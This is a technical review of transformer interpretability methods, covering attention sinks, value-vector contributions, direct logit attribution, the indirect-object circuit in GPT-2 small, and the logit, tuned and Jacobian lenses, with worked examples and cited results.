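On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in all four models and at every removal rate. Norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output ranked second, plain norm-weighted attention third, and raw attention weights last. Adding direction gave the largest gain. The order was much the same on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with one exception in DeepSeek-7B.

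These results depend on protecting sink tokens from removal. The researchers identified sinks by a cosine above 0.95 with the marker that opens the text. Without this protection, raw attention ranked the sinks as the most important tokens, and removing them made the models collapse immediately. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, deteriorated early even when the researchers removed only the lowest-scoring tokens, because most measures gave some of its sinks low scores. A token with a small contribution is therefore not necessarily safe to remove. Ranking tokens across the whole network instead of within each layer also narrowed the advantage of contribution weights.

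The same paper estimated how much of the variance in contributions each factor explains in LLaMA-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance, and attention multiplied by the cosine explained 83%. For the first token, attention explained only 8%, while relative length multiplied by the cosine explained 73%. An attention plot is therefore a rough guide to how much later tokens contribute, but it is nearly useless for the first token.

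### Why sink values are short

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to move. In that case, the weight usually goes to the first token. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies.

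The values at these positions are short. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured them in five LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models and found them 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value in the same head, though their lowest median ratio, 0.05, would mean 20 times. The sink's value also pointed slightly away from the others, with median cosines between −0.1 and −0.2. These are raw value vectors, whose lengths and angles depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates inside the head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in projected values, which don't depend on that choice, with a cosine of about −0.2 between the first token and later ones and about +0.2 among the later ones.

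In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token reportedly receives 0.708 of the attention on average but makes only 0.142 of the contribution. The paper's table gives the same figures for the 3B model, so one of the rows may be a copying error. In the 1B model, the first token's contribution (0.243) is higher than its norm-weighted attention (0.147), although the paper states that including direction lowers the figure in every model.

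The short values come from the weights of the value projection. At a sink position, the residual stream contains a large and nearly fixed vector. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) shows that the key projection isolates this vector, which draws attention to the position, while the value projection maps it almost to zero. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that in a one-layer model, attention to the first token kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long after the model had nearly finished learning its task.

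The first token can attend only to itself. If every text opens with the same marker, the value vector at that position is therefore identical for every prompt, in every layer. What changes from prompt to prompt is how much attention it gets. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, treat this as a gate. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

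$$o_i \approx (1 - a_{i1}) \sum_{1 < j \le i} \hat a_{ij}\, \tilde v_j , \qquad \hat a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}} ,$$

where the $\hat a_{ij}$ are the other weights rescaled to add up to 1. The more attention goes to the sink, the less the head writes. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have the gate built in, since each head has a learnable sink logit, as *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) notes, and no value vector goes with it.

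A head can also be inactive in other ways, for example by spreading its attention over several tokens with short value vectors. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compared 12 scores for finding such heads in 14 models. For each input, it switched off the heads that each score picked out, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. On average, the models could lose more than 12% of their heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The average length of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best score in 8 models and among the top three in 13. Scoring by attention to the first token missed more than 7% of heads.

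### What happens when the first token's value is zero

On the common reading, attending to a sink is a no-op: the head does nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues took their BERT result as support for this. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue instead that a head's many small attention weights add up to a noisy contribution in a direction that most values share, and that the sink's value, which points the other way, cancels part of it.

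Different ways of removing a sink test different things. In the two-position example the output is 0.22. Setting the value at position 1 to zero leaves the attention weights alone and gives 0.4. Deleting the position moves all the attention to position 2 and gives 4. That larger disturbance explains why a language model with a sliding cache breaks down when its first few tokens drop out. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites the finding that perplexity then jumps by orders of magnitude, and that keeping four initial tokens in the cache brings it back down. This shows that the model needs a place to put its attention, but not that the value there matters.

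Fu and colleagues tested the value directly by setting the first token's value to zero in the key-value cache. They offer the outcome as evidence for the no-op reading and call the loss from doing so in all heads negligible. Their own numbers for Qwen3-8B say otherwise:

| Model | Value zeroed in | Average of nine benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no heads | 70.36 | 75.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | all heads | 64.10 | 50.27 |
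| Qwen3-8B | heads with strong sinks | 70.38 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | no heads | 66.91 | 79.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | all heads | 65.90 | 74.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | heads with strong sinks | 67.09 | 79.05 |

A loss of 25 points on MMLU is large, though the GSM8K score hardly changed. The last row for each model supports the no-op reading much better. There, Fu and colleagues zeroed the value only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average, and performance did not drop.

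Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran a similar experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B, using 128 1,024-token stretches of web text. They gradually shrank the first token's value in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily as the value approached zero. They also plotted the outputs of one head. When the first token's value was intact, the head's short outputs were at right angles to the shared direction of the other values or pointed slightly against it. Setting that value to zero moved the same outputs into the cone that contains 90% of the other values, as the cancellation account predicts.

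The two sets of measurements do not conflict. Zeroing the value in all of Qwen3-8B's heads did harm, and so did zeroing it across most layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B. The harmless case is confined to strong sinks, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not test separately. A result from Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, suggests why the strength of the sink should matter. If a sink takes at least a share $1 - \epsilon$ of the attention and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, the length of the sink's value $\tilde v_s$ satisfies

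$$\lVert \tilde v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon} ,$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. Let the output be at most 2% as long as the longest value. A sink with 95% of the attention must then have a value no longer than about 7% of the longest, so there is little left to cancel with. At 50% the bound is above 100% and rules nothing out. Such a head may keep its output short because all its values are short or because they cancel, and in the second case the sink's value may be one of those that do the cancelling.

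*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off individual heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and found that removing those with the most attention on the first token barely affected MMLU scores. But if the sink cancels noise inside a head, switching off the head removes both the noise and the cancellation, so removing whole heads cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

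The evidence that the first token's value matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for why. Zeroing it also removes a fixed vector from the output of heads that hardly use the first token as a sink, and later layers may rely on that vector. Reversing the value while keeping its length would be a sharper test, because if the cancellation account is right, this should hurt performance more than zeroing does. The closest experiment is in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), where turning head outputs towards the sink's value improved the performance of models that handle text, sound and images. This suggests that the direction of this short vector is useful.

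Some sinks are not no-ops. Fesser and colleagues distinguish sinks with near-zero values from "broadcast" sinks, whose values have ordinary length and which add the same vector to every position that attends to them. Both kinds occur in DINOv2, an image model. Zeroing the value changed the model's final representations little for near-zero sinks and a lot for broadcast sinks. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image changed the representations much less than zeroing it, so the shared vector seems to carry little information about the particular image.

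Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found a similar contrast in models that answer questions about images. In four of these models, a few image tokens attracted a large share of the attention on the image. When the researchers edited those tokens' keys to prevent this, accuracy changed by at most three points. In Gemma-4, by contrast, most layers can attend only a limited distance back, and the question often comes too late in the prompt to reach the text's own sink. Image tokens take over the sink's role, but their values have ordinary length and dominate the output of the layers where this happens.

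### Reading a value at a single position

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off an activation. If a probe succeeds on the value vector at position $j$, the information is present there, but a head may still move very little of it. How much the head moves depends on how much attention the reading position gives to $j$, the length of the projected value, and its direction relative to everything else the head mixes in. The length is easy to overlook, because a probe trained on rescaled vectors can read a label from a value too short to have much effect. It is safer to compute the contribution weight for each head at the position where the model makes its prediction, because heads that share a value vector project it differently. A value that contributes a lot to a head's output may still have a small effect on the logits, which also depend on the unembedding.

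The first position needs separate treatment. When it holds a fixed marker, its value vector is the same for every prompt, so a probe trained on it can't recover any information about the prompt. Patching in the value from another prompt, or the average value, leaves the vector unchanged, so neither experiment will show an effect, however much the model depends on the vector. Zeroing and rescaling are usually less attractive, but they are informative here because they do change the vector. If the text begins with an ordinary word instead, the vector depends only on that word.

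Some positions with high attention should not be ignored. Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation marks can attract attention as the first token does, while also holding information gathered from the words before them. The length of the value vector helps to distinguish these cases. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a probe to detect false answers using only how much attention the strongest sinks receive in each head. The single strongest sink was nearly always in the prompt, while weaker ones were more often in the generated answer. Although the probe never saw the value vectors, it relied mostly on sinks whose values were long enough to change a head's output, particularly in the middle layers. This correlation fails in some layers, and the researchers do not claim that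 these sinks cause the errors.

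## Dividing the final prediction among heads and layers

A contribution weight compares a value vector with the output of its own head, but much of that output may be unrelated to the model's next-word prediction. Direct logit attribution measures the related part by applying the unembedding to each component's output, ignoring its effects on later layers. This gives every head and feed-forward layer a share of the final score.

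As Elhage and colleagues described, every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at the last position is a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} o^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l} .$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding of the last token, $o^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ of layer $l$ at that position, and $m^l$ is the output of the feed-forward part of layer $l$ there. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so each term has its own logits.

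Suppose the model has to choose between two tokens, $t$ and $t'$, whose columns in the unembedding are $u_t$ and $u_{t'}$. The difference $g = u_t - u_{t'}$ is the direction in the residual stream that separates them. A component that wrote $f$ has the direct share

$$D(f) = \frac{f\, g}{s} ,$$

where $s$ is the scale of the final normalisation. The shares of all the components add up to the logit of $t$ minus the logit of $t'$. In the tiny two-head model, which has no normalisation, P led Q by 0.5. The embedding contributes −1 to that lead, head 1 contributes −1.5 and head 2 contributes 3.

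### From a head to one value vector

A head's output is itself a sum over source positions, so its share splits further. The value vector at position $j$, read from position $i$, has the direct share

$$D_j = \frac{a_{ij}\, v_j W_O\, g}{s} .$$

The pseudocode in *Who is In Charge?* (2025), which deals with conflicts between instructions from different roles, efficiently computes such shares for the logit of the token that the model ranks first. For each head, it multiplies $W_O$ once by that token's column of the unembedding, which expresses the token's direction in the head's own coordinates (128 numbers in Qwen-3 8B). The share of each source position is then the dot product of this result with the position's value vector, multiplied by its attention weight. The procedure sums the shares over two sets of positions to compare how much each part of the prompt contributed to the logit. *Steering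 Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits a logit between two sources of input. It leaves out normalisation, which scales all components within one prompt equally and so doesn't change their ranking, but can affect comparisons across prompts.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses per-position shares to find the heads that retrieve an answer from earlier text. Older methods identified these heads by attention alone. A large share for position $j$ doesn't show that the token at $j$ supplied the information, since its value vector may also hold information from earlier tokens.

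### A worked example

In this example, head A writes 6 along the direction $g$, head B writes −2, and everything else in the model writes 4. The final scale is 4.

| Component | Written along $g$ | Direct share |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 6 | 1.5 |
| Head B | −2 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 |

A logit difference of 2 makes the right token $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the wrong one. Head A's share can be split among the positions it attends to. If it gives 0.8 of its attention to a position whose projected value has component 7 along $g$, and 0.2 to one whose projected value has component 2, it writes $5.6 + 0.4 = 6$ along $g$. The two value vectors then have shares of 1.4 and 0.1.

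These numbers account for the logit difference in the run that took place, but they don't predict what it would be without head A, because later components may change their outputs when it is removed.

### Why researchers divide differences

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a component that adds 3 to all 50,000 logits does not change the predicted probabilities, even though it contributes 3 to each logit. This constant cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. The difference between two logits also equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator is the same for both.

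Probabilities do not divide this way because the softmax stops the heads' separate effects from adding up. *TPA* (2025), which attributes next-token probabilities to detect made-up answers, therefore uses logits at the level of heads. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.50 and two heads each add 2 to the logit of the same token. Either head alone raises that token's probability to 0.88, but together they raise it only to 0.98.

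If the candidates are "Mary" and "John", the difference leaves out everything that goes into deciding that a name should come next. This is useful for studying how the model picks between names, but a head that raises both names equally gets a share of zero, however important it is for producing a name at all. The difference can also include a bias towards one of the tokens. In GPT-2 small, the learned bias of the final normalisation raises "John" by 1 relative to "Mary" whatever the prompt. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library, runs every sentence twice with the right answer switched, so that the bias cancels in the average.

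### What the frozen scale hides

GPT-2 normalises with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Software can fold every step into neighbouring weights except the division, which it can't fold because the standard deviation depends on every component. Normalising each head's output separately would make all the outputs the same size, and the shares would no longer add up to the final prediction. Researchers therefore record the standard deviation during the run and divide every term by it. In the tutorial's example, the average logit difference computed this way is 3.552, the same as the model's own.

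However, taking a component out of the final vector also changes the vector's scale. Let $T$ be the length of the whole vector along $g$ and $F$ the part that one component wrote, and let $s'$ be the scale without that component. The true change in the logit difference differs from the direct share by

$$\left(\frac{T}{s} - \frac{T-F}{s'}\right) - \frac{F}{s} = (T-F)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right) .$$

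In the worked example, removing head B from the final sum leaves 10. If head B was cancelling part of what other components wrote, the vector is longer without it, and the scale might rise from 4 to 5. The logit difference would then still be $10/5 = 2$, even though head B's share is −0.5.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of text. They compared each head's share in the logit of the correct next token with the effect of subtracting the head's output and normalising again. On average the two differed by 49% of the recomputed effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run with a fixed number in place of each scale. In the small model this removed the gap, because the scale could no longer change, and raised the loss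 by 0.07 compared with an ordinary fine-tuned copy.

The 49% figure applies to single logits in one small model. The gap grows with $T-F$, which is usually smaller for the difference between two close candidates, so the error in a logit difference should usually be smaller too. Checking this doesn't require a second run of the model, because the scale can be recomputed from the recorded final vector alone. The recomputed effects don't add up to the total, though, so they can't replace the shares as a way of dividing it.

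Some components may work mainly by changing the scale. A neuron that lengthens the final vector in directions that the unembedding ignores makes the model less confident by shrinking every logit difference, even though its direct share of each difference is close to zero. Earlier work identified "confidence neurons" in GPT-2, and Baroni and colleagues found that these were inactive in the models without LayerNorm.

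### Who gave the drink to whom

The best-known use of these ideas is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

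To find the heads that act directly on the answer, Wang and colleagues ran the model on similar sentences with three unrelated names. They then pasted one head's output from that run into the original run while holding all other heads fixed. Feed-forward layers could still respond, so the measured effect includes slightly more than the head's direct contribution. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) supported the right name, and the researchers called them name movers. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

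Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to names but lower their logits. L10H7 is the copy-suppressing head whose weight table has a strongly negative diagonal. Direct logit attribution on the tutorial's eight prompts also gives L9H6 and L9H9 the largest positive shares and L10H7 and L11H10 the largest negative ones. L10H7's share is roughly −2, which makes the wrong name about seven times as likely relative to the right one.

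Four heads in layers 7 and 8 supply the information about which name the name movers should copy. From the last position, these heads attend mainly to the second "John". Their output at that position enters the name movers' queries and steers their attention away from "John". Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause. They have little direct effect on the logits.

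To see how much the answer depends on them, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences:

| What the replaced outputs indicate | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Original name and original position of the repeated name | 3.55 |
| Random name, original position | 2.45 |
| Original name, swapped position | −0.99 |
| Swapped name, swapped position | −3.16 |

When both are swapped, the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position matters more than the name, and applying the unembedding to position information does not favour either name.

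Heads in still earlier layers detect that "John" is repeated. They write their outputs at the second "John", not at the end of the sentence, so those outputs are not terms in the sum at the last position, and attribution there cannot assign them any share of the prediction. Yet replacing the position information in their outputs lowered the logit difference almost as much as replacing it in the S-inhibition heads.

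The full circuit has 26 heads and reproduces 87% of the logit difference. It is incomplete, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. But the account suggested a way to fool the model. Since the circuit detects a repeated name, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A list of direct shares, which identifies the heads that copy the answer, would not have suggested this test.

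### Why late layers get most of the credit

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates the two ways in which a head's output $f$ can reach the logits. With normalisation left out,

$$\text{logits} = f\, W_U + R(f)\, W_U ,$$

where $R$ stands for all the computation after the head. Direct logit attribution assigns $f\, W_U$ to the head and assigns everything in $R(f)$ to the later components that wrote it.

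The direct share omits more routes to the logits for heads in earlier layers. A head in the last layer of Qwen-3 8B has one feed-forward layer after it. A head in the first layer has 35 attention layers and 36 feed-forward layers after it, and its output can pass through or skip each one, which makes $2^{71}$ possible routes. The direct share covers only the route that skips them all. Many of the others may carry nothing, but a ranking by direct share still tends to put late heads at the top, even if an earlier layer computed the answer.

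Attribution can also give an early head too much credit. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found such a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer together cancel about 90% of its output. They do this through their value vectors. When the researchers hid the early head's output from these heads' value projections, 91% of it remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally.

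The early head's direct share doesn't reflect this, because attribution counts everything a head wrote as if it were still there at the end. The later heads get shares of the opposite sign, which cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution across a sample of training text. On "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the early head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". But its share stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues fed it unrelated text, so the apparent preference did not come from the sentence. They recommend combining attribution with patching and testing prompts with different right answers, since spurious shares then tend to average out.

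### Shares in larger models

Direct logit attribution is still in use on much larger models. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters as they computed 4×4 determinants and integrals by parts. The models sometimes wrote a minus where a plus belonged, or the reverse, and carried on correctly from there. The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and divided the lead of the written sign over the other sign among heads and feed-forward layers. For wrong signs in determinants, they found these average shares, in logits:

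| Model | Strongest head | Strongest feed-forward layer | Largest drop in the lead from removing one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 2.89 | 1.72 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.00 | 2.89 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | −0.53 | 3.06 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.36 | 1.12 | 0.17 |

The removal tests in the last column mostly used a separate batch of errors, and the Llama shares come from only 16 cases.

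In Phi-4, head 33 of layer 36 had a larger share than any feed-forward layer. Its share on the integrals was 3.99, the largest for any head in the study. But removing it lowered the lead by only 0.46 on determinants and 0.23 on integrals, and the effect vanished on a repeat run. In Gemma-3, by contrast, the strongest head, in the second-to-last layer, had a share of zero on the integrals, yet removing it raised the lead of the wrong sign by 0.51. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the late heads in Gemma-3 act through the feed-forward layers after them, so even a head in the second-to-last layer can have an indirect effect that its share leaves out.

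The researchers learned more from the shares of feed-forward layers when they split the cases by which sign the model had written. In Qwen-2.5, layer 75 added 1.74 to the lead of a wrong minus and subtracted 0.72 from the lead of a wrong plus, so it pushed towards minus either way. In Llama-3.3, layer 79 added to the lead of whichever sign the model wrote, by 1.13 for a minus and 2.99 for a plus. Pooling the cases would give Qwen's layer an average share of about 0.5, which looks like weak support for the written sign and hides the push towards minus.

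Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the models decide the sign in the last quarter of their layers. They argue that an error from earlier layers would be visible in the middle of the network. However, this assumes that an early decision would already be represented along the direction that separates plus from minus. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads determine the choice between two names largely by passing on information about position. A model could similarly track which term of the determinant it has reached and turn that into a sign only at the end.

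Their tests of attention don't rule this out. They ranked heads only in the last 13 layers, so their finding that no single head carries the wrong sign doesn't cover heads in earlier layers. Swapping in average activations from the middle of the network, at the token before the sign, had almost no effect. This suggests that the decision had not yet reached that token, but the information behind it may already have been present at an earlier token, where late heads could read it through their value vectors.

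## Reading intermediate activations as words

The unembedding gives directions in the last layer's residual stream a meaning in words, but nothing in the architecture forces an earlier layer to store the same concept along the same direction. For example, a wrong sign that arises early in a network might not yet lie along the direction that separates plus from minus at the output. A lens assumes a relationship between the earlier and final directions and uses it to translate an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. Direct logit attribution scores components on tokens that the researcher picked beforehand, whereas a lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so it can turn up words that nobody thought to look for.

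### The logit lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer already uses the last layer's coordinates. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the residual stream after layer $l$ at some position, and $f^{(m)}$ everything that layer $m$ adds there, so that

$$x_{\text{final}} = x^{(l)} + \sum_{m>l} f^{(m)} .$$

The lens drops the sum and applies the model's own last steps to what remains:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^{(l)})\, W_U\big) .$$

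The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of roughly the right type and then better guesses, and the list often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "model with 175", the top token was "million" partway up the network and a comma at the end. (The real text continued with "billion".)

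A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation at the end. Its outputs would be exactly the same, but the lens would return gibberish at the layers in between. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. First, each layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction stays as it is unless some layer changes it. Second, the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

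One of the post's examples shows how little a late reading can reveal about where an answer came from. The prompt contained "when people say plasma" and later repeated the phrase, and the model had to predict "plasma" the second time. At the position of the prediction, the lens ranked "plasma" low until the very last layers, but at the word's first occurrence, "plasma" stayed unusually high in the lists for many layers. A late head could plausibly have copied the word from there, but the lens doesn't show whether this happened.

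The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that it breaks down on several other models of the period. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens is also biased towards certain tokens. To measure this bias, the researchers averaged each token's lens probability over a large body of text and compared it with the model's own average probability for that token. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ 75-fold in size, are only 0.0068 bits apart. A token can therefore rank high in a logit-lens list because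 the lens always favours it.

### The tuned lens

To correct this, Belrose and colleagues trained a small translation for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x^{(l)}) = \text{LogitLens}(x^{(l)} A_l + b_l) .$$

Training keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts the $d \times d$ matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final distribution on the same text. The vector approximates what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero, and the matrix allows for a change of coordinates.

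The residual stream's coordinates seem to change between layers. In Pythia 12B, the farther apart two layers were, the less similar their residual stream covariances became, and the covariance often changed sharply at the last layer. A few dimensions, known as rogue dimensions, vary far more than the rest and occur in some layers but not others. Two of them appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the comparison unless they are removed. A lens suited to the last layer's rogue dimensions can misread a layer that has different ones.

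The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and consistently predicted the next token better. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether it relies on information that the model uses. They searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output, then removed them from the model's activations. These directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss in performance, and one trained on LLaMA 13B transferred well to Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B.

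Training a lens to match the model's final output is a good way to predict that output, but a poor way to find the steps that lead to it. If a middle layer represents "Mars" on the way to the answer "red", the training rewards the lens for returning "red".

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, replaced the trained prediction with a measured effect. They asked how the last layer would change if one nudged an activation slightly. The answer for one text is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $m$ and column $n$ is the change in the $n$th number of the final vector for each unit of change in the $m$th number of the activation. The Jacobian lens uses an average of these matrices,

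$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x^{(l)}_{t}} \right] , \qquad \text{JLens}_l(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x J_l)\, W_U\big) ,$$

where $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The researchers averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens.

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both what a concept generally makes the model say and how that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over many texts leaves the general part. Including later positions in the average captures concepts that are not due to come up immediately. At the word "Louvre", for instance, a model may recall "Paris" even though it is unlikely to say it next, and a measure based only on the next token would give this little weight.

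Computing the matrices takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes for each text. Reading an activation afterwards costs a single matrix multiplication.

A toy model with three coordinates and no normalisation shows how the lenses differ. Its unembedding reads the first coordinate as the logit of P and the second as the logit of Q, and ignores the third. The activation in a middle layer is $(0, 0, 1)$. A later feed-forward layer adds three times the third coordinate to the first. A later head uses information from another position to add 5 to the second coordinate. The head does not read the third coordinate, but in ordinary text it adds the 5 exactly when the third coordinate is 1. The final vector is therefore $(3, 5, 1)$, and the model outputs Q.

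| Method | What it puts in place of the later layers | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | the best prediction of the final output | 3 | 5 |
| Jacobian lens | the response to a small nudge | 3 | 0 |
| The model itself | | 3 | 5 |

The logit lens finds nothing because the third coordinate acquires its meaning only later. The tuned lens learns that a 1 in the third coordinate is correlated with the output Q, so it correctly predicts Q even though the activation contributes nothing to that output. Only the Jacobian lens isolates the activation's own effect, but it doesn't indicate that the model will output Q.

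The logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens must agree at the last layer. No layers remain, so the logit lens gives the model's own output. The tuned lens can match that output exactly with $A_l$ equal to the identity matrix and $b_l$ equal to zero. The Jacobian lens also uses the identity matrix, since that is the derivative of the final vector with respect to itself. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the published code for the Jacobian lens adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. At the last layer, averaging would only shrink the identity matrix by a constant factor, which the normalisation cancels. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, because attention sinks there have atypical activations.

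Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known intermediate concept absent from both the prompt and the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four, and the tuned lens was the least reliable. On one prompt, where the intermediate concept was "Mars" and the answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and word fragments below them. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards.

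Other results in the paper support the toy example. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, which the researchers consider a strength. In the two-step prompts, removing its direction for an intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses. In the first third of the network, the learned matrix $A_l$ was close to the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from $b_l$. That vector is the same for every activation, so the improvement it brings doesn't depend on the text.

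### Why a value vector must first pass through the output projection

All three lenses take a row of $d$ numbers in residual-stream coordinates. A value vector in Qwen-3 8B is too short to multiply by the unembedding. In GPT-2 medium, it is easier to apply a lens directly to head activations by mistake, because the 16 heads each have a width of 64 and their concatenated activations have 1,024 numbers, the same as the residual stream. Software will multiply this row by the unembedding and return a list of words without raising an error, but the list is arbitrary because the coordinates inside a head have no fixed meaning.

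Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, tested this on GPT-2 medium with 100 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements such as "The capital of Norway is". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. On the pass that produced the answer, they recorded the activation $z$ of every head and applied the logit lens both to $z$ padded with zeros to full width and to $z$ multiplied by the head's block of $W_O$. They took the 50 highest-ranked tokens from each version and counted how many were also in the top 50 for the attention layer's output, for the residual stream after the layer, and for the model's final output. Two random sets of 50 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would share about 0.05 tokens on average.

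Without $W_O$, the head activations showed no alignment with any of the three at any depth. With $W_O$, the overlap rose with depth and dropped somewhat in the final layers. Katz and Belinkov conclude that the numbers between $W_V$ and $W_O$ act as coefficients. This fits the algebra, since $z W_O^h$ is a weighted sum in which $z$ holds the weights and only the 64 rows of the head's output block have a meaning in words.

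They then looked at individual heads and value vectors, this time always using $W_O$. Only the few heads with the longest outputs shared much vocabulary with their attention layer's output. The value vectors that received the most attention shared the most vocabulary with their head. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one projected value at "Japan" in layer 14 pointed strongly to "Tokyo". The top tokens for the two largest heads were "Yamato" and "cities". According to the lens, the probability of "Tokyo" rose from under 1% before that attention layer to 25% after it.

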